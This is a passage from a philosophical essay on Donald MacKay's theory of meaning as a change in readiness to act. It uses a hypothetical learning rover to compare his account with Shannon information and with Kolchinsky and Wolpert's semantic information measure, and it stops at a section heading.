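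Setting all these weightings by hand would take a great deal of work, so MacKay proposed that the machine acquire them by a kind of natural selection. A signal would indicate whether the latest sequence of words made sense and raise or lower the chance of that sequence recurring. A person could provide the signal, as one would with a child, or the machine could extract its own corrections from a large supply of ordinary English text, which is roughly how language models now get much of their training. MacKay added that signals from an outside field of activity could make the output relevant as well as meaningful.

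The rover has no text to learn from, but its charge meter can do the same job. Suppose each of its five acts starts with a weight of 1 in every situation, and the chance of an act is its weight divided by the total:

P(act) = weight of the act ÷ sum of all five weights

At first, the rover has a 1/5 chance of choosing "turn left" when the left sensor reads higher. Whenever the charge rises, the rover adds 1 to the weight of each act that led up to the rise, for the situation in which the act occurred. If "turn left" gains 15 and the other acts gain nothing, its chance becomes 16/20, or 80 per cent. In practice, some useless acts would also gain weight because they happened to come before a successful one, and the learning would take longer.

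In this version, the rover learns to turn left when its left sensor reads brighter, without the engineer writing a rule for it. The connection between sensor and turn grows stronger because, in this room and with this lamp, turning that way tends to end in a charged battery. In a room where a mirror reversed left and right, the same rover would learn to turn right when its left sensor reads brighter.

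### Organisers, recognition and contemplation

The rover needs more than single acts, because the right act often depends on the ones before it. MacKay's organisers are learned routines that put acts into a useful order. "Operational Aspects of Intellect", his paper for a 1958 symposium at Teddington, explains how trial and error builds them. The surroundings make a demand on a goal-directed system when it must perform certain acts in them to reach its goal.

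The lamp makes such a demand on the rover. Brightness falls with the square of the distance, so if a sensor reads 9 at four metres from the lamp, it will read 16 at three metres, 36 at two and 144 at one. After many runs the rover has an organiser that works like this:

1. Turn until the left and right readings match.
2. Advance one metre and divide the new reading by the old one.
3. Use the result to set a counter, K, to the number of advances still needed.
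4. Forecast the next reading, advance, subtract 1 from K, and correct K if the forecast was wrong.
5. When K reaches 0, wait.

An increase from 9 to 16 is a factor of about 1.8, and the right setting for K is then 2. The rover can find this setting without the inverse-square law. At first, it tries settings at random. A setting gains weight if the rover stops where the panel charges, and loses weight if it stops short or hits the base of the lamp. The forecasts improve in the same way, by competition between better and worse guesses.

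On MacKay's account, the routine that matches the demand also serves as the system's symbol for it. This routine, the organiser, has its form because of what it is for. A routine with a different structure, such as one that turned away from the brighter side, would not match the lamp and could not serve as its symbol. In Newell and Simon's programs, by contrast, a symbol can have any shape and designate any expression, so somebody or something has to set up the link between the two.

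The 1950 talk already contained the main part of this idea. MacKay distinguished recognition from reception. His artefact receives a signal when its sensors change, but to recognise something it has to respond by replication, producing internal activity that reproduces the form of the input. MacKay held that such a response amounts to naming the thing received. The rover's sensors receive light from both the lamp and a distant window. As the rover advances, the organiser's forecasts agree with the lamp readings. The window reading hardly changes, so the forecasts fail and the routine breaks off. In MacKay's sense, the rover therefore recognises only the lamp. Recognising it again later means re-evoking the same organiser.

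The lamp produces different readings depending on its direction and distance. MacKay described abstraction as the problem of naming an invariant, something that stays the same as the signals change. He proposed looking for the invariant in the response. A machine might explore flat shapes, for example, by moving a feeler round their edges. Triangles of different sizes and tilts require different movements, but every triangle takes three straight runs with a corner after each. A routine built from those component acts matches any triangle. Similarly, the rover's turns and its settings of K vary from run to run, but the lamp routine stays the same.

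MacKay thought that an artefact could go on to discover invariants for itself by a statistical process, and could generate hypotheses as abstractions from its own "abstractive activity". For example, the rover might have a second organiser for getting round furniture, and running it first might often make the lamp routine succeed. A further routine that started the two in order would then match a regularity in how the rover interacts with the room, and no single sensor reading would correspond to that regularity.

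An organiser can also run when its object is absent, and MacKay treated this internal reactivation as the basis of contemplation. Suppose the engineer adds a second lamp, and past runs have left the rover with a routine setting of two advances for the first lamp and seven for the second. With five points of charge left, the rover could disconnect its wheels, run the routine with each setting and subtract a point for each advance. Only the first run would end with any charge remaining, so the selection circuit could then reconnect the wheels and start the routine with that setting. This is contemplation only in a loose sense, but the rover would have used its lamp routine to choose between the lamps without moving towards either.

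### Why the weight of evidence needs its own variable

The rover may have good or poor evidence that the lamp is two advances away. The strength of that evidence needs its own physical variable, separate from the counter K, which records the distance. If K recorded both, with a lower number for weaker evidence, a 1 could mean either "certainly one advance" or "possibly two", and the rover would stop short whenever its sensors were poor.

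MacKay came to this separation through his work on measurement. The website Information Philosopher quotes his recollection that he worked on very short electrical pulses at the end of the Second World War and kept running into limits on accuracy. Finer resolution in time, for instance, always seemed to reduce resolution in frequency. He later sorted measures of information into two groups. Structural measures count the independent features a representation can have. One of these was Dennis Gabor's "logon", the smallest area a signal can occupy on a chart of frequency against time. Metrical measures give the weight of evidence. MacKay's example was the statistician R. A. Fisher's 1935 measure, which in the simplest case is 1 divided by the variance, or spread, of the measurements.

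If the readings of the rover's light sensor have a variance of 4, one reading has a weight of 1/4. Averaging n independent readings divides the variance by n, so the weight of the average is n/4, which is 1 for four readings and 4 for sixteen. The rover can store this weight as a second voltage, W. More readings from the same spot raise W and leave K unchanged, unless they show that K was wrong.

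W affects what the rover does by way of the selection circuit, which contains some random electrical noise. "Operational Aspects of Intellect" gives a part in this to two ratios, signal-to-noise and bias-to-noise. A textbook model of a noisy switch shows what each of them controls. Let s be the push that present evidence gives towards an act, which grows with W. Let b be the bias, a standing push for or against the act that earlier experience has left behind. Let σ be the typical size of the noise. If the act occurs whenever the total of signal, bias and noise is above zero, and the noise follows a bell curve, then

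P(act) = Φ(s/σ + b/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a certain point.

| Signal-to-noise, s/σ | Bias-to-noise, b/σ | Chance of the act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 1 | −1 | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 98% |
| 0 | 2 | 98% |

The signal-to-noise ratio controls how much present evidence affects the choice, and the bias-to-noise ratio controls how much past experience does. A rover with a bias against advancing needs stronger evidence of a lamp before it moves. In the last row, the rover advances almost every time with no evidence, which fits the remark in MacKay's talk that the mechanism has analogues of weighing evidence, "prejudiced or otherwise". If the noise increases, both ratios fall and the choice gets closer to a coin toss. The added noise is useful while the rover is still learning, because the rover keeps trying acts it would otherwise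 have dropped, but it is wasteful once the lamp organiser works. MacKay thought that the choices of such an artefact could be statistically reasonable yet individually unpredictable, and he attributed whatever creativeness it had to randomness.

### Where the representation is

Suppose the rover starts four metres from the lamp and advances once. Its reading goes from 9 to 16, and the organiser sets K to 2. An engineer who opened the case and measured the counter would find the voltage for 2. On its own, that voltage doesn't represent the lamp's distance, just as the number in the car-park program didn't represent cars.

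In the working rover, the voltage is part of a cycle. Light from the lamp leads to the setting, which controls how far the wheels turn. The wheels bring the panel to the lamp or fail to, and the effect on the battery makes the same setting more or less likely next time. The best candidate for the representation is the counter in this role, together with the organiser that uses it and the mismatch that activates the organiser. The engineer's voltmeter reading leaves out this circulation of information, which MacKay thought was what marked behaviour as mindlike. He thought an analysis with no room for it would lose the mind altogether.

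MacKay similarly says that when someone falls in love, the person is in love, and it would be a misuse of language to say that their nerve cells are. By the same reasoning, if anything here represents the lamp as two advances away, the rover does, and the counter is the vehicle of that representation.

Nothing in the cycle has to read the counter. The voltage closes a relay, the relay powers the wheels, and the relay would work in the same way if K counted something else. But the counter's meaning matters to what the system does, unlike the meaning of the word painted on the paperweight. The voltage for 2 produces two advances after this rise in brightness because earlier runs with that setting ended at the lamp. Had the lamp been five advances away on those runs, the setting would have lost its weight, and a different voltage would now be closing the relay. So the counter's relation to the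 lamp helps explain both what the counter is about and why it has its effects. An account of content has to explain both, and the twenty-questions code does not provide such an explanation.

The engineer chose the target of 80 and the five acts, and she arranged for a rise in charge to strengthen a connection. But she did not decide that a 1.8-fold rise in brightness should set K to 2, and she may never find out that it does.

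### Matching and coping

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the rover represents anything. Perhaps the organiser only enables the rover to cope with the lamp. Rowers, for example, develop calluses where the oar repeatedly rubs their hands. The calluses are thickest where the friction is worst, and they protect the hands, but they aren't about the oar. So a structure can match a recurrent demand, and exist because of that demand, without representing it.

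MacKay held that an artefact with a constant way of balancing some invariant can "ipso facto" name it. The callus suggests that such balancing is not enough for naming, and so does a simpler rover. Suppose the engineer removes the organiser and connects each light sensor to the wheels so that the rover turns towards the brighter side, advances, and stops when the readings reach 144, the brightness at one metre. It will reach the lamp nearly as often as before. We can explain each success by how light acts on the sensors and how the sensors act on the wheels, so calling the circuit a symbol for the lamp adds nothing to the explanation.

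The two rovers behave differently when the lamp fails for ten seconds. The simple rover has readings of zero on both sides, so nothing turns it or stops it, and it drives straight past the charging position and into the base. The rover with the organiser has K at 2. If it is designed to treat a zero reading as no evidence either way, K keeps its value, and the rover advances twice and waits. When the light comes back, the panel starts charging. Because the lamp was off during those two advances, its light cannot explain them, and the explanation has to mention a state inside the rover that corresponded to where the lamp was.

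Acting in the absence of a stimulus is still not enough for representation. A staircase timer keeps the light on for two minutes after somebody presses the button, but it would be odd to say that the timer represents the person on the stairs. The timer only produces a delayed reaction, and so would K if it were just an order to advance twice.

But K does more than that. If a cleaner pushes the rover back a metre during the power cut, the wheel counter registers the movement and K goes from 2 to 3, whereas pushing the person on the stairs back down a few steps would not affect the timer. The same value of K can also lead to different acts. If somebody plugs the rover into a charger and its reading rises to 95, the mismatch changes sign and the rover stays where it is. When the light returns, the organiser compares its forecast with the reading and corrects K if they disagree, but the timer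 cannot check whether anybody is still on the stairs.

MacKay's claim therefore needs a restriction that his 1950 wording lacks. Matching a demand is merely coping if the match lasts no longer than the contact that produces it, as with the light-following rover, or if nothing in the system can correct it, as with the timer. There are much better grounds for saying that an organiser represents the lamp if it keeps track of the lamp as the system moves, supports different acts under different goals, and changes in response to new evidence. The thermostat does not meet this standard, but the rover does in a very limited way, for one lamp and one number.

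The rover would keep track of the lamp even if nobody found it convenient to describe its circuits that way, which is a reply to the sceptic who says the phrase is just a convenient description. With nobody in the room, K would still go up when the rover rolled back, and the rover would still reach the lamp in the dark. A stronger objection is that the lamp, the source of light and the charging place are all two advances away, and nothing so far determines which of them K is about. K also matters to the rover mostly in situations that haven't happened. On an ordinary run no one pushes the rover, the power stays on and the charge never reaches 95, so its behaviour may look just like that of the simpler machine, although the two are ready to do different things.

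## Meaning as a change in readiness to act

MacKay used differences in readiness, like the one between the two rovers, to explain what a message means. Someone who learns at lunchtime that the last bus leaves at ten may do nothing about it all afternoon. But she is now ready to leave a party before ten, or to book a taxi if she wants to stay later. The standard theory of information does not account for this readiness.

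### What Shannon's measure counts

Shannon was working on an engineering problem, how to get messages accurately across a telephone line or a radio link. In his theory, the amount of information in a signal depends on how improbable the signal was. A signal with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, and the average over all the signals that a source might send is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose the engineer fits the rover with a radio that receives one of two tones each morning. If the tones are equally likely, each carries 1 bit. If the high tone sounds on nine mornings out of ten, it carries 0.15 bits and the low tone carries 3.3. The average then falls to 0.47 bits.

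The formula uses only probabilities, so H would be the same whether the high tone announced an ordinary day and the low tone a fire, or the reverse, as long as each tone occurred just as often. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), which proposes a semantic information theory for language models, describes Shannon's theory as agnostic about meaning and concerned only with error-free reception. According to Adams, a remark Shannon made about meaning was a large part of why it took so long for anyone to apply his theory to minds.

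Mutual information relates the signal to a second thing, but it still isn't enough for aboutness because it is symmetric. If the rover's counter K carries 2 bits of information about the distance to the lamp, the distance also carries 2 bits about K, but nobody thinks the distance is about the counter.

### Selecting from a range of states

MacKay developed his alternative in a series of papers beginning with *Operational aspects of some fundamental concepts of human communication* (1955). The American Scientific Affiliation's bibliography records that he presented it in the Netherlands in 1953 and gave later papers on meaning and on questions and commands at London symposia in 1955 and 1960. He collected them in *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (1969).

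At any moment a receiver is in some state of conditional readiness, which can be written as a table of the probability of each act in each circumstance that might arise. The receiver could have been in many other states, and these make up its range. MacKay defines the meaning of a message as its selective function on that range, which is its role in selecting one state of readiness rather than another. A message that selects nothing is meaningless to that receiver, and one that could make more than one selection is ambiguous.

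The rover's radio shows how this differs from counting bits. Suppose that on half of all mornings somebody puts up a mirror that reverses left and right in the light reaching the rover's sensors. Independently, on half of all mornings somebody lays a low plank in front of the lamp and takes it away an hour later. Driving into the plank wastes charge, so the rover does better to wait. The radio reports on the mirror and the plank, each with its own pair of tones, and the rover has learned to respond to them over many mornings of trial and error. The table gives some of the rover's probabilities before either report, and after each of two signals alone.

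| Circumstance | Act | Before | After "mirror up" | After "plank down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge low, left sensor brighter | turn left | 45% | 5% | 45% |
| | turn right | 45% | 85% | 45% |
| Charge low, right sensor brighter | turn left | 45% | 85% | 45% |
| | turn right | 45% | 5% | 45% |
| Charge low, readings match | advance | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| | wait | 45% | 45% | 85% |
| Charge at 80 | wait | 100% | 100% | 100% |

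Each signal had a probability of one half, so each carries 1 bit. A rover with reports on both the mirror and the plank would be in one of four states of readiness, since each object may be present or absent. The mirror signal leaves two of these states open and the plank signal leaves a different pair, so each gives log₂(4/2) = 1 bit. The signals therefore carry the same amount of information by Shannon's measure, but they differ in meaning on MacKay's definition, which depends on which states are left.

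The effect may also not show in the rover's behavior. If the rover is facing the lamp when the mirror signal arrives, the probabilities of its next act do not change. The signal changes what the rover does only if one sensor later receives more light than the other, which may not happen all day.

### Why a repeated message still means something

The change that a message makes depends on where the receiver started, so we can't simply identify the message's meaning with that change. For example, after the mirror signal, the rover has an 85 per cent chance of turning right when its left sensor is brighter. If the chance was 45 per cent beforehand, the signal raises it by 40 points. If the radio had just reported that there was no mirror, the chance was 5 per cent, and the mirror signal, sent as a correction, raises it by 80 points. If the rover received the same signal a minute ago, the chance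 is already 85 per cent and doesn't change.

All three mirror signals make the same selection, which MacKay counts as their meaning. If the meaning were the change in readiness, the signal would mean something different on each of these occasions and nothing on the last. But a person who hears "your taxi is here" a second time understands it as well as she did the first time. A false message has a meaning too, because the signal would make the same selection even if somebody had forgotten to put up the mirror that morning.

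Repeating a signal can still be useful. If the radio is noisy, the rover may have given the first signal little weight, and a second one can strengthen the same selection without changing what the signal means.

### Intended, received and conventional meaning

A message can have several selective functions at once. Suppose a man texts his neighbour that his back door is open, hoping she will let herself in for tea, but she thinks of burglars and goes round to shut it. MacKay distinguishes the intended meaning, the selective function the sender wants the message to have on the receiver, from the received meaning, the function it actually has. The conventional meaning is the function it would have on a standard receiver, in this case a competent speaker of English who knows nothing about the tea or the burglars.

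Intended meaning requires a sender with aims of their own, and conventional meaning requires a community and someone to decide who counts as its standard member. Received meaning requires only a signal and a receiver with a range of states, so it is the kind that matters for intrinsic intentionality. The lamp's light has no sender or convention behind it, but it selects among the rover's states of readiness whenever it reaches the sensors.

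The definition covers internal states as well as messages. The mirror tone lasts a second, and a voltage inside the rover then maintains the selection until evening. The voltage has the same selective effect on the rover's acts as the tone did, so if the tone had a received meaning, there is some reason to say the voltage has content.

### Questions and commands

Many philosophers follow Gottlob Frege in holding that "the plank is down" and "is the plank down?" express the same thought with different force, since the speaker asserts the thought in one and asks whether it is true in the other. MacKay instead analyses questions and commands by how they change readiness to act.

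In his account, a questioner shows a gap in her own readiness and invites the receiver to fill it. Before the radio report arrives, the rover is as likely to advance as to wait when its readings match. If it could send a second rover a message showing this undecided part of its table, the message would work as a question, and a reply that moved the numbers to 5 and 85 would answer it. The question's received meaning would be the second rover's readiness to send the missing information.

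A statement changes what a receiver is ready to do given its goals, whereas a command is meant to select among those goals. If the engineer sends a signal that lowers the rover's target charge from 80 to 60, the rover will stop looking for the lamp sooner, but it will be no better or worse prepared for mirrors and planks.

People are a more complicated case, because a soldier can understand an order perfectly and refuse to obey it. The order then has a received meaning, but it has not selected the goal the officer intended. The soldier is instead ready to be punished, to argue, or to predict what the rest of the platoon will do. To be ready in these ways, he has to take the order as a sign of what the officer wants, so he needs the internal model of communication that Kochen and colleagues require. The rover has no such model, so nothing it does could count as understanding an order and refusing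 it.

### Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure

MacKay's definition identifies meanings but does not quantify them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) later proposed a theory that does, in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, although they did not design it as a version of his. They define semantic information as the information a physical system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. They use "syntactic information" for ordinary correlation, regardless of meaning.

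The method has several steps. The scientist divides the world into a system X and an environment Y, and specifies how probable each combination of their states is at the start. She also picks a time τ at which to check how the system is doing, and a viability function V, which measures its "degree of existence". Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy,

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ. V is high when the probability is concentrated on a few states. This makes some sense for an organism, because only a minute fraction of the ways of arranging its atoms would leave it alive. If the probability is spread over a great many arrangements, the organism is almost certainly dead.

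Next comes the scrambling. The scientist breaks the correlation between system and environment at the start, while keeping the probabilities of each taken separately, and works out what would happen from there. The loss of viability is

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

For example, she could imagine shuffling rocks among the fields where they lie. A year later they would be about as intact as if they had not been moved, so ΔV is close to zero. The same is true of hurricanes, if she moves them to other places with warm sea and cool air. Birds that remember where they hid food would do much worse after a shuffle, because their memories would lead them to the wrong places.

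Complete scrambling shows that some of the information matters but not which part. The scientist therefore tries partial scramblings, each of which makes the system unable to tell certain states of the environment apart. She looks for the one that leaves the least mutual information while keeping V as high as it was. The remaining information is the semantic information. In one of the paper's examples, a system has 1 bit about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival. Scrambling can remove those 1,000 bits without lowering V, so only 1 of the 1,001 bits is semantic information.

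Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent in a row of five locations, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle with exact information about where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. It moves towards the food and eats when it comes within one location of it. If the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it gains nothing by telling these three apart. Merging them leaves three cases, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and

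(2/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits

of semantic information. Scrambling all the information costs the agent about 22.1 bits of viability. In a second version the agent moves away from the food. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but they now harm it, and ΔV is about −13.7.

The theory also assigns a content to each state of the system. This content is the probability of each state of the environment, given the system's state, after the best partial scrambling has removed whatever doesn't matter. For example, when the agent's target is location 2, the content is that the food is equally likely to be in location 2, 3 or 4.

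### Where the measure departs from MacKay

Both accounts explain meaning by the difference that information makes to a system, and neither needs a reader. They differ most obviously in that MacKay allows a system any goal, while Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider only continued existence. Suppose the rover's battery is so large that hitting the plank never affects whether the rover gets through the day. If viability is the chance that the battery isn't flat by evening, scrambling the rover's information about the plank would leave its viability unchanged, so that information is not semantic on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. On MacKay's definition, "plank down" still has a meaning, because it changes what the rover is ready to do when its readings match.

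The accounts also treat unrealised possibilities differently. A rover's readiness for a power cut is part of its state even if a power cut never happens. Kolchinsky and Wolpert average over what happens from an assumed starting distribution, so a circumstance that never occurs in any of those runs adds nothing to the average.

Their measure also depends on choices that the scientist makes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise theories that start from an externally assigned goal, because the resulting meaning belongs to the scientist and not to the system. Yet they concede that the scientist determines their viability function too. They defend the function by saying that it applies to any physical system, that nearly every other goal requires the system to keep existing, and that it may be possible in principle to derive the function from the dynamics of the system and its environment. In *The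 Physics of Life*, a review that Kolchinsky co-wrote, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) go further and describe viability as emerging from those dynamics and not externally imposed. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's more cautious statement of 2018 seems right until somebody derives the function for the system in question. The measured effects can still be real, because once the scientist has defined survival, whether the bird's memories help it survive is a fact about the bird.

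### What researchers have done with it

*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies the measure to a simulated forager that finds food with a sensor, and uses the forager's expected lifetime as its viability. As the sensor gets noisier, lifetime stays about the same until the noise reaches a point called the semantic threshold, then begins to fall. The University of Rochester explains the idea with a bird moved 100 feet through its forest, which loses some of its correlations with its surroundings but keeps enough to survive. Bartlett and colleagues report similar thresholds in Daisy-World, a model of a planet whose living things help regulate its climate, and in networks of coupled oscillators.

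Engineers who study molecular communication have also taken up the theory. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) measures a simulated bacterium's semantic information as the lowest flow of information from its surroundings that doesn't significantly reduce its viability. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), Maurizio Magarini reported that such bacteria do not need the greatest possible mutual information to survive best. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) widens the definition to cover information that a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence". That brings the measure much closer to MacKay's view, but a drug-delivery system's goal comes from its designer.

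The bacterial studies measure information flow as transfer entropy, which is how much the environment's present state helps to predict the system's next state, given the system's own present state. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) warns that this kind of prediction is not generally equivalent to causal effect. The warning applies more to the number of bits than to the claim that they matter, because the scrambling used to test that claim is an intervention.

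Two other 2026 proposals tie meaning to survival. *A Matter of Time* (2026) suggests an index of how far a system builds or maintains its own interpreters, the parts that connect signal-like structures to their effects. The index gives more weight to interpreters that matter more for the system's viability. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) concerns an embodied artificial agent that can die permanently and that learns from the consequences of words what they allow it to do. A word the agent learned this way would have a received meaning in MacKay's sense, whatever its conventional meaning.

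*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates how much influence language-model agents have. This quantity, called empowerment, is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state of its environment, given the present state. It differs from semantic information because an agent could have a lot of influence without needing any particular piece of information to survive. A high empowerment score therefore would not show that an agent's states have semantic information.

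### Does readiness depend on everything else?

How a message changes someone's readiness to act depends on her other beliefs and on what she wants. A walker who learns that it is raining will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, thinks umbrellas work and believes that hers is in the hall. A gardener who hears the same news puts away the watering can. If meaning is a selection among states of readiness, the news seems to mean something different to each of them, and its meaning for the walker would change whenever she changed her mind about umbrellas. Philosophers call this kind of dependence holism.

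The rover example suggests a partial reply. Suppose a second rover has a light-sensitive cargo and turns away from lamps. When the left sensor is brighter and there is no mirror, the first rover turns left 85 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. With the mirror up, these figures are reversed. The signal "mirror up" therefore makes the two rovers ready for opposite acts, but in each it selects the state that the rover would be in without a mirror, with left and right exchanged. This shared pattern is a better candidate for the signal's common meaning than any particular act.

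The reply doesn't cover every difference in background. A third rover might have learned that whoever puts up the mirror also swaps the leads to its wheels. The two reversals cancel, so "mirror up" doesn't change how it turns, and the pattern disappears. We could exclude this rover as non-standard, which is in effect how conventional meaning works. That is reasonable for a message in a public language, but for a state inside a machine it would bring back an external interpreter, because somebody would have to choose the standard.

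Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure depends on the same thing. Of the 2.32 bits of information their agent has about the food, 1.37 are semantic because the agent can reach one location on either side. If it could reach two, it would eat at once wherever the food was, and none of the bits would be semantic, even though its stored target and the food would be the same.

Holism is a bigger problem for shared and stable meaning than for intrinsic meaning. The rest of the rover's readiness is in the rover, so content that depends on it does not depend on an observer. Stability still matters because if everything a system learned changed the content of all its other states, it could never reject exactly what it had accepted before. MacKay's account requires patterns like the left-right exchange to survive most ordinary learning, and whether they do is an empirical question about each system.

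### Knowledge that changes no action

Ava may know that Napoleon died in 1821 and never act on it. If meaning consists in readiness to act, this knowledge seems to have no meaning. MacKay can answer that readiness is conditional. Ava would give the date if asked, and she would notice a mistake in a museum label. Kochen and colleagues set a similar condition for understanding a feature of the environment. The system's internal organisation must be able to "take adequate account of it", but the system need not be able to express its understanding in words.

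Some stored information can never affect what an agent does. For example, the engineer could add a memory cell that records the colour of the lamp and connect it to nothing else. MacKay's definition implies that this cell means nothing to the rover, which seems right even though the engineer could read the colour from it with a voltmeter.

Ava's case is hard because most of what she is ready to do about Napoleon involves words. If her belief is about Napoleon only because she is ready to say "1821", and the word "Napoleon" is about him only because of what speakers believe, the explanation is circular. It avoids this only if some of her readiness, like the rover's, concerns the world without depending on language. Her readiness to look for his tomb in Paris would help, but she may have little such readiness for remote or abstract subjects.

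Idle knowledge is a more serious problem for Kolchinsky and Wolpert if their measure is supposed to be an account of aboutness. Knowing when Napoleon died almost certainly does nothing for Ava's survival, so the measure counts it as meaningless, yet her belief is plainly about him. The measure can also leave out useful knowledge. Suppose a bird remembers two stores of food and needs only one to get through the winter. Scrambling its memory of just one store, whichever it is, does not affect its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recognise such cases and say that the system has redundant sources of semantic information, so that more than one partial scrambling is optimal. But each optimal scrambling keeps one memory and discards the other, while on any ordinary view the bird's memories are about both stores at once. MacKay's definition handles this better, since the bird is ready to fly to either.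 Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure is best understood as measuring how much of its information a system needs, rather than what the system's states are about.

Meaning might instead be defined without reference to action. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes an agent that only observes its environment, and defines the meaning of an observation in terms of the agent's model for predicting what comes next. This definition can account for idle knowledge, since a fact can change predictions without changing any movement. MacKay could accept something similar by counting forecasts and inferences among the acts a system is ready to perform, and his organisers already make forecasts. But if drawing an inference counts as an act, nearly every belief affects the system's readiness to infer nearly every other, which makes the problem of holism worse.

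## Norms, error and what exactly is represented

On MacKay's definition, a message means the same thing whether it is true or false, because it makes the same selection either way. But the definition doesn't explain what makes a message false. To call "mirror up" false on a day without a mirror, we need a standard for judging the signal and we need to know what it was about, since it could be false about mirrors and true about something else.

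### Missing a target and being wrong

Missing a target is different from being wrong, so a control loop does not provide a standard of correctness just by having a target and registering when it has missed it. Suppose the rover's target is 80. If its meter correctly reads 30, there is a mismatch of 50, but nothing in the rover is in error. If the meter is stuck at 80 when the true value is lower, the reading is false, but there is no mismatch.

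Information doesn't provide the standard either. Suppose the lamp is equally often on the rover's left and on its right. Without the mirror, the left sensor reads brighter exactly when the lamp is on the left, so the sensors carry 1 bit about the lamp's side. If somebody puts up the mirror permanently, the left sensor reads brighter exactly when the lamp is on the right. The sensors still carry 1 bit, but a rover that learned to steer without the mirror will now turn the wrong way every time. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a person who puts on glasses that flip the image and then reaches to the left for something on the right. A measure of correlation gives us no grounds for saying, as we want to, that her visual system misrepresents where things are.

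Correlation also doesn't pick out a single content, as the galvanometer example showed. Baker and colleagues describe a cell in the visual cortex whose activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a small piece of texture. Many machine-learning researchers would say that the cell represents all three, which is harmless when studying the mathematics of a network's layers.

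### MacKay on evaluation

MacKay thought that a goal-directed system needs a way to evaluate its situation. He wrote about this in "The Mechanization of Normative Behavior" (1967), a short commentary called "Evaluation as an indicator of intention" (1978), and "Evaluation: The Missing Link between Cognition and Action" (1984). "Conscious Agency with Unsplit and Split Brains" (1980) sets out the main steps.

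An organism needs information to select, from moment to moment, among the things it can do. Raw data from the senses are not enough, because a charge reading of 30 does not determine any action until something assesses it. MacKay argues that the system must therefore have a stage that judges the data against criteria and determines whether and how to correct the situation. A human supervisor sets these criteria for a thermostat, but an autonomous organism normally reorders its goals and priorities internally, and MacKay calls whatever does this the supervisory system. Because people have so many goals, norms and satisfactions, and pursue different ones under different conditions, he thinks the human supervisory system must have several levels, probably with feedback between them.

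A crude supervisory system for the rover might work as follows. The engineer gives the rover parcels to deliver, and the rover ranks possible outcomes by a cost:

cost = a × (80 − charge) + b × (parcels still waiting)

Let a be 1 and b be 20. With a charge of 30 and four parcels waiting, delivering them all would use 15 points of charge and lead to a cost of 65. Recharging first would lead to a cost of 80, so the rover delivers. With a charge of 20, delivering leads to a cost of 75 and recharging still leads to 80, so the rover delivers again and ends up with 5 points of charge, which may not get it back to the lamp. If a supervisor triples a whenever the charge is below 25, delivering at a charge of 20 leads to a cost of 225, so the rover recharges first. Its priorities have changed even though the parcels matter as much as before.

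The supervisor can also revise a goal. Suppose the battery ages until it can hold only 75 points. A rover with a fixed target of 80 would wait beside the lamp forever, just as a thermostat keeps a weak boiler on all winter. A supervisor that detects a constant mismatch of 5 points after an hour of waiting could lower the target to 75.

This revision relies on a further criterion, the one-hour limit, which the engineer also wrote. MacKay's suggestion of feedback between levels helps a little. The system might shorten the limit when undelivered parcels pile up and lengthen it after repeated flat batteries, so that no criterion is permanently exempt from revision. But the system must hold something fixed while it revises the rest. It also receives information about itself only after a delay. MacKay argues that no system can contain a complete and accurate description of its own immediate future,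 because taking in the description would change the state it describes. He does allow the supervisory system to receive information about its own activity, which in a person could lead to thoughts such as "There I go making the same mistake as before".

A thermostat cannot compare different kinds of outcome, give up on a target it cannot reach or record how well its way of acting has worked. Evaluation of this kind gives a system an internal standard by which outcomes are good or bad, though whether that standard is really the system's own may depend on where it came from.

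A change of goal also affects which internal states are useful. Baker and colleagues mention a rat in a maze, for which information about the texture of the walls is useless while it looks for food but useful once it looks for a place to climb out. MacKay's conditional readiness already covers such cases because it includes what the rat would do if its goal changed.

However, a bad outcome doesn't always mean that the state was false. If K is correctly at 2 but somebody has laid a plank in the way, the rover still fails to recharge. To tell whether K was false when the rover failed, we have to know what K was about.

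### The rover and the torch

One evening somebody switches off the lamp and leaves a lit torch on the floor, four metres from the rover and pointing at it. The torch's brightness falls off with distance just as the lamp's does. The rover has 30 points of charge, and its light sensors are low on its front, in the beam. It advances a metre, the reading goes from 9 to 16, and the organiser sets K to 2. The next two forecasts, 36 and 144, are exactly right. K reaches 0 and the rover waits. But the solar panel is on the rover's back, above the beam, so the charge stays at 27.

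Whether the rover made a mistake, such as taking the torch for the lamp, depends on what K = 2 meant. The table lists three candidates for what K represents as two advances ahead, and four situations in which the readings would be the same.

| What is really ahead | "lamp" | "bright light" | "place where charge rises" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lamp, working normally | true | true | true |
| the torch on the floor | false | true | false |
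| the lamp, with a bulb whose light the panel cannot use | true | true | false |
| an electric fire that glows and charges the panel | false | true | true |

The rover encountered only the situation in the first row while it was learning, so its record of success fits all three candidates equally well. Philosophers have had the same argument about frogs, which snap at flies but also at small dark pellets. The frog's state might mean "fly", "small dark moving thing" or "food", and in an ordinary pond these usually go together.

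### Dretske and Neander

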